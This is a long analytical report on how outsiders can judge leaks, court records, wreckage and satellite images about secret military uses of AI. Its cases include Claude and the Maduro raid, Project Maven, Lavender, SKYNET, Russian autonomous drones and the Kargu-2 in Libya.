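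In a memorandum of 2 March, Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the negotiations, complained that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of their technology in "our warfighting systems" during active operations. He later explained that an unnamed Anthropic executive had made a comment to a company that supplies operational software. The released documents don't show whether the executive was worried about the law, ethics or Claude's ability to do the job. Amodei later told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

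A senior official has therefore indicated in writing that the military used Claude during an operation, which Anthropic refuses to discuss. This falls just short of the fourth level of claim because Michael didn't name the operation. The dates roughly fit Venezuela, but that name would have to come from another source. The incident also shows that Anthropic can learn something about how Claude is used even though it can't read prompts, since at least one executive had heard enough about a particular use to ask about it.

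Litigation also showed that some dramatic claims were exaggerated. Michael had written that Anthropic demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Explaining this under oath, he described a December 2025 meeting at which Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon could call them to request an exception to one of the two limits. Judge Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any other control over operations. She also noted that Michael had emailed Amodei about the contract on 4 March, the day Anthropic received its formal designation as a threat, to say "I think we are very close here".

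Anthropic's claims need the same care. In its complaint, Anthropic alleged that the department had previously agreed to the two limits. Lin's more precise account is that the partners whose platforms the Pentagon used had agreed to them. The department clearly knew about the limits and used Claude anyway, but a partner signing a usage policy doesn't mean the department agreed to it.

Several of these facts are "undisputed", which in a lawsuit means only that the other side did not contest them with evidence. The Pentagon's silence is more reassuring when it had the knowledge and motive to object, as with Anthropic's lack of access to its models. It is weaker support for the company's statement that government customers had only ever praised Claude's performance, since the Pentagon's lawyers may not have thought that worth contesting.

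Court documents can also repeat claims that no one in the case has tested. In her order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Lin mentioned that the NSA had begun to deploy Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, but her sources were news reports. The order therefore doesn't independently confirm the NSA's use of the model.

### Where the two cases stand

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, Lin blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, and she set aside the designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. The government's appeal of the March order was still open in October, as the appeals court had paused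 it to wait for the other case.

That case concerns a separate exclusion under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing, and Anthropic lost it. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused in April to suspend the exclusion. The Pentagon reaffirmed the designation in early June, according to Miller's *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (2026). On 25 September the court upheld the Pentagon's decision, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The 2–1 majority found "ample support" for the view that keeping Claude in military systems was a security risk, in a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Lin had called the government's evidence "slim".

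The Pentagon can therefore still keep Claude out of its systems, while Lin's ruling protects the company's work with other agencies. The Intercept described the ban as "overturned," which was only partly right even at the time, because the exclusion under the 2018 law had stayed in force.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that they would probably agree. Since 2018, the full court has reversed panel rulings in favour of the executive branch in three major cases.

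## Judging leaks and anonymous sources

The court files in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon mention a military operation without naming it. Newspapers had named it weeks before the company sued, relying on anonymous sources. Such leaks are almost the only public evidence that AI was used in a particular operation. They are hard to check because readers can't question the source and often can't see what the reporter saw.

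### Six questions to ask in order

It helps to start with what the source could know, since the answer may make the other questions pointless.

1. Would this source know? "People familiar with the matter" could mean the analyst who typed the prompts or an aide who heard about it at lunch. A good report explains how the source learned the fact.
2. Is there a document? A document fixes the wording and the date, and other people can examine it. It may still be a draft, a sales pitch or a plan that nobody carried out.
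3. How many independent sources are there? Two officials who attended the same briefing count as one source for what the briefer told them.
4. What does the source gain? A motive doesn't make a claim false, but a claim that could hurt the person making it deserves more trust.
5. Which level of claim is asserted? A source may know only that a unit had the software, while the headline has the software choosing a target.
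6. What exactly is denied? As with company statements, the reader can cross out whatever the denial covers and look at what is left.

Outsiders can easily mistake repetition for confirmation. Suppose an outsider gives a story a 50% chance of being true, and thinks a source is four times as likely to tell it if it is true as if it is false. One such source raises the chance to 80%, and a second, independent one raises it to 94%. If the second source only heard the story from the first, the chance stays at 80%, even if fifty newspapers then repeat the story.

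### Claude and the capture of Maduro

On 13 February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the US military had used Claude in the 3 January operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. In the version republished by To Vima (2026), the Journal attributed this to "people familiar with the matter", who said the military had used Claude through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. That version doesn't describe any task Claude performed, but it lists what AI tools can do in general, from summarising documents to controlling drones, which a hurried reader could mistake for a description of the raid. In a fuller version, summarised in SAN's *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review*, the Journal said it wasn't clear how the military had used the model.

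Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026) cited two people with knowledge of the situation who said that the military had used Claude during the active operation and not only to prepare for it. Axios could not confirm what Claude did or whether its use was connected to Palantir. The Journal's sources were sure about Palantir, and this difference is a small sign that the accounts were separate, though the two outlets may have spoken to some of the same people.

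Most other outlets were repeating the Journal's report, and the careful ones made that clear. Reuters wrote the same day that it "could not immediately verify the report" (Méndez and Babu). Nearly a month later, NPR's *Anthropic sues the Trump administration over 'supply chain risk' label* (2026) still carried a note that NPR had not independently confirmed the report. The Guardian's story, reposted as *US Military Used Anthropic's AI Model Claude in Venezuela Raid, Report Says* (Christou, 2026), credited the Journal in its opening sentence.

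Some of the retellings also made the claim stronger. Small Wars Journal's *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Maduro Venezuela Raid* (2026) summarised the Journal's report four days later and added that the mission reportedly included "AI-enabled targeting" that helped with the bombing. The text in To Vima mentions the bombing but doesn't connect it to AI. IBTimes UK's *Report Claims US Military Used AI Model Claude in Venezuela Operation* changed Axios's two sources "with knowledge" to sources "with direct knowledge", which would be a much stronger reason to think they knew. By 24 February, a photo caption in Axios's *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) referred to "the Maduro raid, in which Claude was used" without any attribution.

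Fox News' *AI tool Claude helped capture Venezuelan dictator Maduro in US military raid* (2026) relied on the Journal for its main claim but added an anonymous source, who said that Anthropic had visibility into both classified and unclassified use of Claude and was confident that all of it complied with the company's policy. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later found that Anthropic has no direct visibility into how the Pentagon uses the model. The source may have meant that partners such as Palantir pass some information to Anthropic, or may have been wrong.

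#### The question to Palantir

Reporting soon focused on a conversation between Anthropic and Palantir. A senior administration official told Axios that Anthropic had asked whether the military had used its software in the raid, and that the question had alarmed the Pentagon. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), published two days after the first story, quoted the official as adding that one executive had asked another in a way that implied disapproval, because troops had shot people during the raid.

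The official had a lot to gain from this account. The Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its limits on military use, and a company that objected after a successful raid would look like an unreliable supplier. That motive is a good reason to doubt how the official described the executive's tone, but a weaker reason to doubt that the conversation took place, since both companies would know if the official had invented it.

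Anthropic's denial of the account was narrower than Axios suggested when it wrote that the company "flatly denied" it. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company had not discussed the use of Claude for specific operations with the Pentagon, or with industry partners "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters". This leaves open the possibility that Anthropic asked Palantir a technical question about the raid. The company also did not deny that the military had used Claude in the raid, but refused to comment on it.

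The official said Anthropic had asked *whether* the military used Claude, but in the Journal's version, as SAN summarised it, an Anthropic employee had asked *how* Palantir's customer used it. Someone who asks "how" already believes that Claude was used, so the Journal's wording is better evidence that it was.

#### What has been confirmed since

On 6 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, discussed the raid by name on a podcast. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports that Michael described Anthropic's question to Palantir and said he had wondered what would happen if the software went down or refused a request in "the next fight like this one". That worry makes little sense unless the military had used the software in the raid. Ma also reported that Anthropic had called the question routine, which fits the exception in its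 earlier denial.

This is much better evidence than the February reports, because Michael is a named official who would be expected to have access to the facts. But he doesn't independently confirm everything in those reports, since he may have learned of the use from Palantir and may even have been the anonymous official who spoke to Axios. His later court declarations describe the incident without naming the operation, and they add weight mainly because he made them under penalty of perjury.

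The appeals court in Washington has added less to the public record than some headlines suggest. Its April order, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), refers to Claude's use "in connection with various military operations" since 2024. Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) notes that the September opinion mentions a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms barred Claude's use in an overseas operation then under way. According to Bot Mutiny, the opinion connects the dispute to Maduro only through media reports that Anthropic had put into the record.

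The story had therefore passed from newspapers to a court filing, then to a court opinion, and back to newspapers. *AI Technology Played a Key Role in U.S. Capture of Nicolás Maduro* (Martinez, 2026) repeated a White House correspondent's view that the ruling "confirmed" Claude's involvement. It also acknowledged that the court did not identify the operation and that Claude's function remains undisclosed, so nothing in the article supports the "key role" in its headline.

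The military very likely used Claude in the raid. Two news organisations had sources for it, a senior official has since spoken as though it were true, and neither side has denied it in months of litigation. This evidence supports a claim at the fourth level, use in a named operation, but there is no public evidence for the fifth. Claude may have translated intercepted messages, summarised reports or done something far more important, and no released document or named witness has established which.

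### Google and Project Maven

The 2018 disclosure of Google's work for the Pentagon also began with anonymous sources, but documents soon followed. On 6 March that year Gizmodo reported that Google was providing AI software to help analyse drone footage for Project Maven. Employees had read about the work on an internal mailing list the week before, and some were outraged. Google's employees were well placed to know about the project, and the company confirmed it, adding that the technology "flags images for human review, and is for non-offensive uses only".

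The confirmation showed that Google was involved but not what the military would do with the results. Software that marks a lorry in a video doesn't fire at anything, but an officer can use the mark to plan a strike. The term "non-offensive" described Google's part of the process but not the later steps.

Contract searches had missed the project because Google was a subcontractor. Days after Gizmodo's story, The Intercept reported that the work ran through ECS Federal, the Virginia company that later held the deleted contract to "examine data and develop algorithms". Subcontract data is so patchy that a search for Google would probably have found nothing. Without the leak, anyone who found ECS Federal in the contract record would have had no reason to connect it to Google.

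Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, had told staff that the contract was worth $9 million. Leaked emails obtained by The Intercept later showed that Google's sales staff expected $15 million over 18 months. They also thought the program might eventually spend $250 million a year, though this was only a sales forecast. In another leaked email, published by the New York Times, the scientist Fei-Fei Li advised colleagues to "avoid at ALL COSTS any mention or implication of AI" when announcing the deal. Because the writers did not expect the public to read these emails, the emails are better evidence of what Google wanted than its press statements are.

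More than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, and in June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract. The leaks did not show that the military had used Google's software in a particular strike, because the employees knew about the company's dealings with the Pentagon but could not see what happened at a drone base.

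### Lavender

On 3 April 2024, +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published an investigation by Yuval Abraham based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers had served in the war in Gaza and had taken part in the operations they described. They said a program called Lavender rated Palestinians by how likely they were to belong to an armed group.

The officers said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. The army approved its use after checking a sample and finding it was right about 90% of the time. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. Two of the officers said the army was willing to kill 15 or 20 civilians to kill one junior fighter.

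These claims reach the fifth level because the officers described how a program's output led to decisions to bomb. They knew the process firsthand, and by describing their own part in it they exposed themselves to blame. But each had seen only part of a large army, and 20 seconds may have been typical of one office for a few weeks. The Guardian published the accounts the same day, but Abraham had shared them with the newspaper in advance, so the two publications count as one set of sources.

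In its reply to the Guardian, the army said it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives" or tries to predict whether someone is one. It called the system "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", and not a list of people approved for attack. It said analysts had to examine each target independently.

The reply contradicts the officers on whether the software made predictions and on how carefully people checked them. It concedes that a database existed and that analysts used it when choosing targets. The reply is in the present tense, so on its own it would not rule out a program that the army used in October 2023 and then dropped.

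About a week later, the Guardian reported on a video from a February 2023 conference at Tel Aviv University. In it, the head of AI at Israel's Unit 8200 described a machine-learning tool that started with known members of a group and looked for similar people. He said that the army had used it against Hamas in May 2021 and that people still made the decisions. The lecture took place before the war, so it could not show what happened during it, but it made the claim that the army does not try to predict who belongs to a group much harder to believe.

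Later reporting supported other parts of the story. In December 2024 the New York Times, which had interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, reported that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike, close to the figure in Abraham's article. The same month the Washington Post described Lavender as giving each person a percentage score. In April 2025 the New York Times reported that the developers had trained Lavender on confirmed Hamas members and that Israel had used it early in the war to help choose targets.

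None of these outlets published a list of sources, so they may have spoken to some of the same officers as Abraham. Even so, the claim that Lavender existed, made predictions and helped the army choose targets is now well supported. The figures of 37,000 names, 20 seconds and 90% accuracy depend much more on Abraham's original six officers. His later work gives some reason to trust his handling of sources. He also worked on the Guardian's report about Unit 8200's cloud storage, and Microsoft's own review supported parts of that report.

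### SKYNET

A genuine document can mislead as badly as an unreliable source. In May 2015 The Intercept published NSA slides about SKYNET, a program that used machine learning on phone records from Pakistan. The slides were among the many NSA files that Edward Snowden, a former contractor, had leaked. Their authenticity was never seriously in doubt, but people disagreed about what the program was for.

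According to the slides, SKYNET looked for couriers who carried messages between al-Qaeda's leaders. It examined where a phone had travelled, whom its owner called and how often the owner swapped SIM cards, then scored the phone by how closely these patterns resembled those of known couriers. One of the top results was a number that probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, whose job involved travelling to meet militants. One slide labelled him a member of al-Qaeda, which he denied.

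In February 2016 Ars Technica ran an article under a headline suggesting that the program might be killing thousands of innocent people. Its argument rested partly on the error rates in the slides. When the NSA set the program to miss half of the real couriers, the program wrongly flagged 0.008% of everyone else. That rate would mean about 4,400 innocent people flagged among the 55 million whose records it covered. Patrick Ball, a human rights statistician, also criticised the NSA's testing because it used only seven known couriers, far too few to measure reliably how well the program would find others.

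The criticism of the statistics was sound, but the slides did not link flagging people to killing them. They described preliminary results and contained no order to strike anyone. Martin Robbins pointed out in the Guardian that the aim was to find couriers, whom an intelligence agency would usually rather follow than kill because they lead to more important people. Zaidan, who had ranked near the top, was still alive and giving interviews.

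These numbers make an automatic kill list unlikely. If there were 100 real couriers among the 55 million people, the program would find 50 of them along with the 4,400 innocent people, so only about one name in 90 would be right. Estimates of everyone killed by US drones in Pakistan between 2004 and early 2016 range from about 2,500 to 4,000, fewer than the number of people the program would have flagged by mistake. Such a list could still be useful for deciding whose calls to examine next.

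SKYNET may still have had some connection with drone strikes. Michael Hayden, a former head of both the NSA and the CIA, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata". A name from SKYNET could have started an investigation that ended in a strike. Zaidan sued the US government in 2017, arguing that it had put him on a kill list. A judge dismissed his claim the next year, finding that a link between SKYNET's results and such a list was possible but speculative. The slides are strong evidence that the NSA built and tested the program, but weak evidence about how anyone used its results.

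Researchers are less likely to make this mistake if they ask what a document was for. A technical presentation describes what a method can do, often to win support for it. To find out whether a score led to a strike, a researcher would need evidence from later in the process, such as testimony from someone who approved strikes or a target file that cites the score.

### Who leaks, and what punishment changes

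Sources' motives affect which facts come out. Google's employees wanted to stop a contract, some of the Israeli officers were disturbed by what they had done, and the US official who spoke to Axios was bargaining with a supplier. An employee who objects to a project tends to reveal its most troubling feature, while an official in a negotiation reveals whatever puts pressure on the other side.

Governments also disclose secrets that make them look good. In September 2026, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, told a conference that the agency's hackers had built the "flawless intelligence picture" behind Maduro's capture (Matishak, 2026, *CIA official touts agency's Cyber Mission Center in capture of Venezuela's Maduro*). Ellis was in a position to know and spoke on the record, but he was also praising his own agency. An official is much less likely to volunteer that a cyber operation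 or an AI model failed.

People who leak secret documents without permission can go to prison, and US courts don't let them argue in their defence that the public needed to know. Daniel Hale, a former Air Force analyst who leaked documents about drone strikes, received 45 months in prison in 2021. Reality Winner, an NSA contractor who sent The Intercept a report on Russian hacking, received 63 months in 2018. The Intercept had shown the government a copy to check that the report was genuine. Creases in the pages suggested it had been printed, and the NSA's records showed only six people had printed it.

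Prosecutions like Winner's probably deter people from leaking documents more than from talking to reporters, because a conversation leaves fewer traces. If so, outsiders will get fewer collections of documents like Snowden's and more stories like the one about Venezuela, which rely on unnamed people and include nothing to examine. Prosecutions also do little to deter officials who leak with their superiors' approval, so a larger share of leaks may serve the government's purposes. Nobody can measure these effects well, because there is no count of the leaks that fear prevented.

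Reporters who use confidential sources have recently come under more legal pressure in the United States. In April 2025 the Justice Department dropped a policy that had largely stopped prosecutors from seizing reporters' records in leak investigations. In January 2026 the FBI searched a Washington Post reporter's home while investigating a contractor accused of keeping classified files. To protect a source, a reporter may now publish less about how the source knew something, which makes the report harder for others to judge.

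Dissent inside AI companies carries less legal risk than leaking classified information. Google's staff could read about Maven in 2018 because the company discussed it on ordinary mailing lists. When a company's work moves to classified networks, only employees with clearances see it, and they risk prosecution as well as their jobs if they disclose it. Employees without clearances can still reveal what they know about contracts, company policy and arguments with customers.

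Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior robotics engineer, resigned from OpenAI in March 2026 and objected publicly that surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomy had "deserved more deliberation than they got", as Ma reported. In Anthropic's lawsuit that year, 38 employees of major AI companies told the court that the government's measures risked discouraging debate among the people who best understood the technology. These on-the-record statements are good evidence of disagreement about the Pentagon deals, but not of how any military unit used a model.

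Winner's case shows why it is safer for someone who receives a leaked document to describe its contents to an official, or retype a passage, than to hand over a copy. Copies can carry creases, file data or the faint yellow dots that many colour printers add to record the machine and the time. Other outsiders can still ask the publisher how it checked the document, even if it can't tell them where the document came from.

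## Physical evidence, photographs and satellite images

Outsiders depend less on anonymous sources when they can examine the equipment, but AI is software, which usually leaves nothing to see. A program that ranks ships runs on a server in a guarded building, and the building looks the same from outside whether or not the program is running. Even a weapon reveals little in flight. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a legal case study by Rešlová, reprints an article in which Zachary Kallenborn, a drone researcher, told The Verge that a Turkish attack drone called the Kargu-2, used autonomously, "will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually".

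Secret uses of AI leave some visible traces. Weapons sometimes crash or fail to explode, and the other side can take their circuit boards apart. Suppliers and armed forces show their software in videos and photographs. Large computing sites need buildings, cooling equipment and power supplies, which satellites can photograph.

### Taking a weapon apart

By early August 2026, Ukraine's military intelligence agency had identified 5,816 foreign-made components in 202 Russian weapons systems, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine claims it found over 5,000 foreign-made components* (2026). Most such parts are unrelated to AI, so an examiner looking for AI starts with the processor and the camera.

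In the Russian V2U attack drone, for example, the agency found a Chinese-built Leetop A203 computer with an Nvidia Jetson Orin processor, according to Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone*. This kind of processor can analyse video on board, but its presence doesn't show how the drone actually used it. Many Russian and Ukrainian drones use AI only in the last stage of an attack, after a human pilot has chosen the target, and the same processor can be used for that.

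The next step is to copy the software, if the memory survived the explosion and isn't encrypted. The most useful files are the list of objects the program can recognise, the code that turns a recognised object into steering commands, stored maps, and logs of past flights. A log could show whether the drone had a working radio link when it began its final dive.

The examiner then tests whether the device can steer without a link. A drone with no antenna can't be piloted by radio, but some drones trail a fibre-optic cable instead, and others fly to preset coordinates. One way to tell is to run the computer on a bench with no link and play it video of a likely target. If the steering commands change as the target moves across the picture, the computer is using the video to steer.

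Finally, the examiner compares several samples. If half of a country's drones of one type carried a certain program, two drones picked at random would both have it 25% of the time, but ten would all have it only about 0.1% of the time. Recovered drones aren't the random sample this calculation assumes, since those that failed to explode may be early prototypes with more faults than the rest. Recovering several matching boards months apart makes it less likely that somebody planted the evidence.

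### The drones in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian Molniya drone flying towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia hit a wall and exploded, killing three civilians. Kramer (2026) reported in August that no human pilot had guided it, in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. Ukrainian officers and drone experts said operators had programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station, where it chose its exact target, most likely a propane tank.

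Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists the grounds for this conclusion. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Investigators found Jetson Orin computers with unencrypted data inside the drones. They could see terrain images for navigation, and they said the code showed which kinds of target the drone had learned to attack.

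The missing antennas and the radio silence are good evidence that no pilot was controlling the drones by radio. But a drone flying to preset coordinates would be just as silent, so the claim that these drones chose their own targets depends mainly on the code. The published description of the code comes from the Ukrainian side, which has an interest in making Russian weapons look alarming. Meduza's list doesn't include a bench test. Ukraine could address much of this doubt by letting a foreign laboratory examine a copy of the software.

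The hardware is easier to check. Ukrainian officials showed reporters the wreckage of two unexploded drones. The Times photographed the computer inside each and sent the pictures to Nvidia, which confirmed that they showed a Jetson Orin. Nvidia doesn't sell the computer in Russia but said it was widely available from resellers, so its presence doesn't show that Nvidia supplied the Russian military. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called the module "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. The module is better evidence of AI on board than of full autonomy, since investigators have found such modules in several types of Russian weapon.

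The link to the three deaths is weaker. A forensic team examined wreckage from the fatal strike, but Meduza points out that the Times article doesn't show the wreckage. It is also unclear whether the computer that investigators read came from the drone that exploded or from an intact one. However, Ukraine had found similar wreckage before 6 July and said Russia had been testing such drones in the city since May.

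Russia has very probably tested drones there that choose their own aiming point. One of them probably killed the three people, though this is less certain. Even if one did, a person had chosen the petrol station, and the drone was probably aiming at a tank, not at the victims. OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, blurred these distinctions. It described the drone as having "independently selected and struck a gas station" and counted the attack among the first "confirmed" cases of its kind, whereas in Kramer's account operators selected the station and the drone hit a wall.

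A Ukrainian manufacturer said that ten fully autonomous drones had killed two Russian soldiers in a test near Bakhmut two years earlier, according to a New Scientist report summarised in Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026). The manufacturer may know exactly what instructions the drones had, which is hard to establish from wreckage. But it sells drones and may benefit from the claim, and outsiders would need a flight log or a recovered drone to check it.

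### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known claim about an autonomous killing rests on much less evidence. The Kargu-2 is a four-rotor drone made by the Turkish company STM. A person can fly it, or it can steer itself by image recognition. In March 2021 the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) mentioned it in a 548-page report on the civil war there. The Panel described how forces allied with the government in Tripoli had driven back Khalifa Haftar's troops in 2020 with Turkish help. It said that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's convoys and retreating soldiers. It described the autonomous weapons as "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

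The passage doesn't give the date or place of any Kargu-2 attack, or identify anyone killed in one. The "or" leaves open which weapons hit which targets. "Programmed to attack" could mean that operators had switched on the autonomous mode, or only that the drone had one. The Verge took the "significant casualties" in the next paragraph to mean Haftar's forces, but the Panel was writing about his Pantsir air-defence systems.

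The Panel also gave little support for the claim. It pointed to a one-page infographic on the drone and listed the Kargu-2 in a table as a Turkish arms transfer identified on 27 May 2020, two months after the offensive began. For another weapon in the same table, it stated more than 80% confidence, based on pictures of wreckage, but it gave no such figure for the Kargu-2. Trimble (2021), in *UN*, reported that a footnote credited the claim to a single confidential source. In the Panel's text, that footnote follows the sentence after the claim, which is about the jamming of Haftar's drones, so the source may not have mentioned the Kargu-2.

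Few people noticed the passage until late May 2021, when the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published an article by Kallenborn. Its headline asked whether anyone had used a flying killer robot in Libya and answered "Quite possibly". Other publications were less careful:

- Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) opened with the statement that a self-targeting drone had "attacked soldiers", and added "if confirmed" in the next sentence.
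- The campaign group behind Stop Killer Robots' *Response to report of killer robots in Libya* wrote that the UN report had "revealed" the use of autonomous weapons. It quoted the Panel's sentence with an ellipsis in place of the armed drones, which removed the alternative explanation.
- The headline of DroneXL's *First person killed by Turkish killer drone* turned the possible attack into a death.

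Kallenborn himself was more cautious, saying in George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren’t science fiction* (2021), "We don't know if the weapon was used autonomously to attack people." Jack McDonald of King's College London pointed out that long-range missiles and howitzers were also used in the same fighting, which makes it harder to attribute casualties to any one weapon. Another expert, Ulrike Franke, questioned whether the drone had caused any casualties, according to NPR (2021).

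Turkey's denials don't settle the matter either. The EurAsian Times reported that STM's chief executive insisted an operator must press a button before the drone attacks. Yet the company had advertised the Kargu-2 as using machine learning against targets that included people. The Turkish official quoted in TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* acknowledged that autonomous attack was technically possible but said the Turkish armed forces' procedures ruled it out. That statement leaves open what Libyan operators might have done.

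The evidence supports the claim that Turkey sent Kargu-2s to Libya, and the Panel's account makes it likely that Tripoli's forces used them in the fighting. Neither establishes that any of the drones attacked without an operator, let alone killed somebody that way. Investigators would need something like a recovered drone whose log showed that it was in autonomous mode and had no link to an operator when it attacked.

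### Screenshots and demonstrations

The picture with the Bulletin's article showed a Kargu drone diving towards a target. It came from a promotional video, according to the caption in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 121*. Such a video can show that a company has built something that worked at least once, under conditions the company chose, but not what happened in Libya.

Pictures of software can be more useful if outsiders check the details. Suppose the maker of Tidemark, the invented ship-ranking program, displays a screenshot at a trade fair. The menus may include the name of a data feed or a related program, which researchers can then search for in contracts and résumés. A banner reading "SECRET" is weak evidence that the program runs on a Secret network, because a designer can add one to a mock-up.

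The map is more useful because most large ships broadcast their identity and position, and commercial services archive the signals. If a dozen ships on the screen match the archive at one hour, Tidemark was probably displaying real data, and outsiders know the earliest date the picture could have been made. If none match, the maker probably invented the data. A few missing ships would prove little, because crews can switch the signal off. The UN Panel found that one cargo ship suspected of carrying weapons to Libya had stopped broadcasting for just over three days.

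A photograph of Tidemark on the wall of a working fleet headquarters would be stronger evidence, because it would show that the unit had the program. But the photograph could have been taken during an exercise, so a researcher should look for the original file, the date and other photographs of the same event before linking it to an operation.

### Satellite images of data centres

A large AI system needs a building full of chips. The research group Epoch AI, which also studied AI companies' job postings, estimates the size of commercial data centres, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the procedure. Analysts look for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which in combination distinguish a data centre from a warehouse. They then count the cooling units and measure features such as the fans, because the equipment has to remove the heat that the computers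 produce:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit implied almost the same figure. Epoch AI's estimates of IT power, the electricity available to the computers, allow for heat from other equipment. It expects about 80% of these estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

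The method can produce large errors if analysts misidentify the cooling system. Epoch AI once calculated 1,500 MW for a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of that size, because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Standard Amazon data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside, so the model doesn't cover them.

A series of images can also show when construction happened. In April 2025 the company Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", but anyone relying on its announcement would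 have misjudged the schedule by months.

Satellite images don't show the chips inside a building or the model running on them. Epoch AI usually infers the type of chip from the owner's estimated purchases and the date the site opened. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* covers a commercial site with a known owner. It estimates the site's IT power at 237 MW and its computing capacity at the equivalent of 199,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but marks the likely user, Google DeepMind, as "speculative". An operator can also replace one model with another, or switch from weather forecasts to intelligence reports, without changing anything outside the building.

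Secret computing may be too small to find. The Federation's study concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW because smaller ones can fit inside ordinary buildings. Omaha's figures imply about 1.2 kilowatts per H100 equivalent, so a headquarters with the equivalent of 64 H100s would need only about 76 kilowatts and could install them in a room. Even among commercial sites, Epoch AI estimated in December 2026 that its database covered only 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30% to 79%.

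People can also hide activity from satellites. The UN Panel found that crews delivering weapons to Libyan ports stopped unloading during the 90 minutes a day when commercial satellites passed over. Nobody can hide a large new building this way, but a delivery of chips is much easier to conceal. Thermal images may eventually help show whether a finished site is running, though not what it is computing.

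### Which levels each trace can reach

The table shows how far each kind of physical evidence usually goes without help from other sources.

| Trace | Level it usually reaches | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered weapon, software unreadable | Use of the weapon in an attack, but not use of AI | Whether a person steered it |
| Recovered weapon with readable code and logs | Use of AI in an attack, sometimes its effect on the choice of target | What the operators knew and intended |
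| Supplier's screenshot or demonstration | Short of purchase: the product exists | Whether anyone bought it |
| Photograph of software in a working headquarters | Use by a unit, or at least availability to it | Whether staff relied on it in an operation |
| Satellite images of a data centre | Short of purchase: computing capacity exists | Who uses it, with which model and why |

Evidence from a recovered weapon can reach the fifth level because the computer that chose the target may be in the wreckage. With a program such as the Maven Smart System, the computer stays in a data centre and people act on its output elsewhere. Satellite images of the bombed school in Minab, for instance, can help show what a strike hit, but not whether a program's recommendation led anyone to choose the target.

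## How often past reports turned out right

Outsiders can now check some past claims about secret AI against better evidence that has since emerged. The fifteen public claims below date from 2018 to 2026. They all attracted attention and were specific enough to check, but they are not a random sample.

### Fifteen claims, graded

The grades reflect what was public by early December 2026:

- Confirmed: an official record, or somebody in a position to know, later supported the main claim without relying on the original report.
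- Partly confirmed: such evidence supports only part of the claim, or implies it without stating it.
- Wrong: the source withdrew the claim, or such evidence contradicts it.
- Unresolved: everything else, including claims that are probably true.

A denial alone doesn't make a claim wrong. A claim's level is the strongest of the five that it asserts. For example, a claim that a drone chose its own target counts as an effect on a decision.

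| Date | Claim | Kind of source | Level | What later evidence showed | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mar 2018 | Google supplies AI for Project Maven | Employees, through the press | Purchase | Google acknowledged it | Confirmed |
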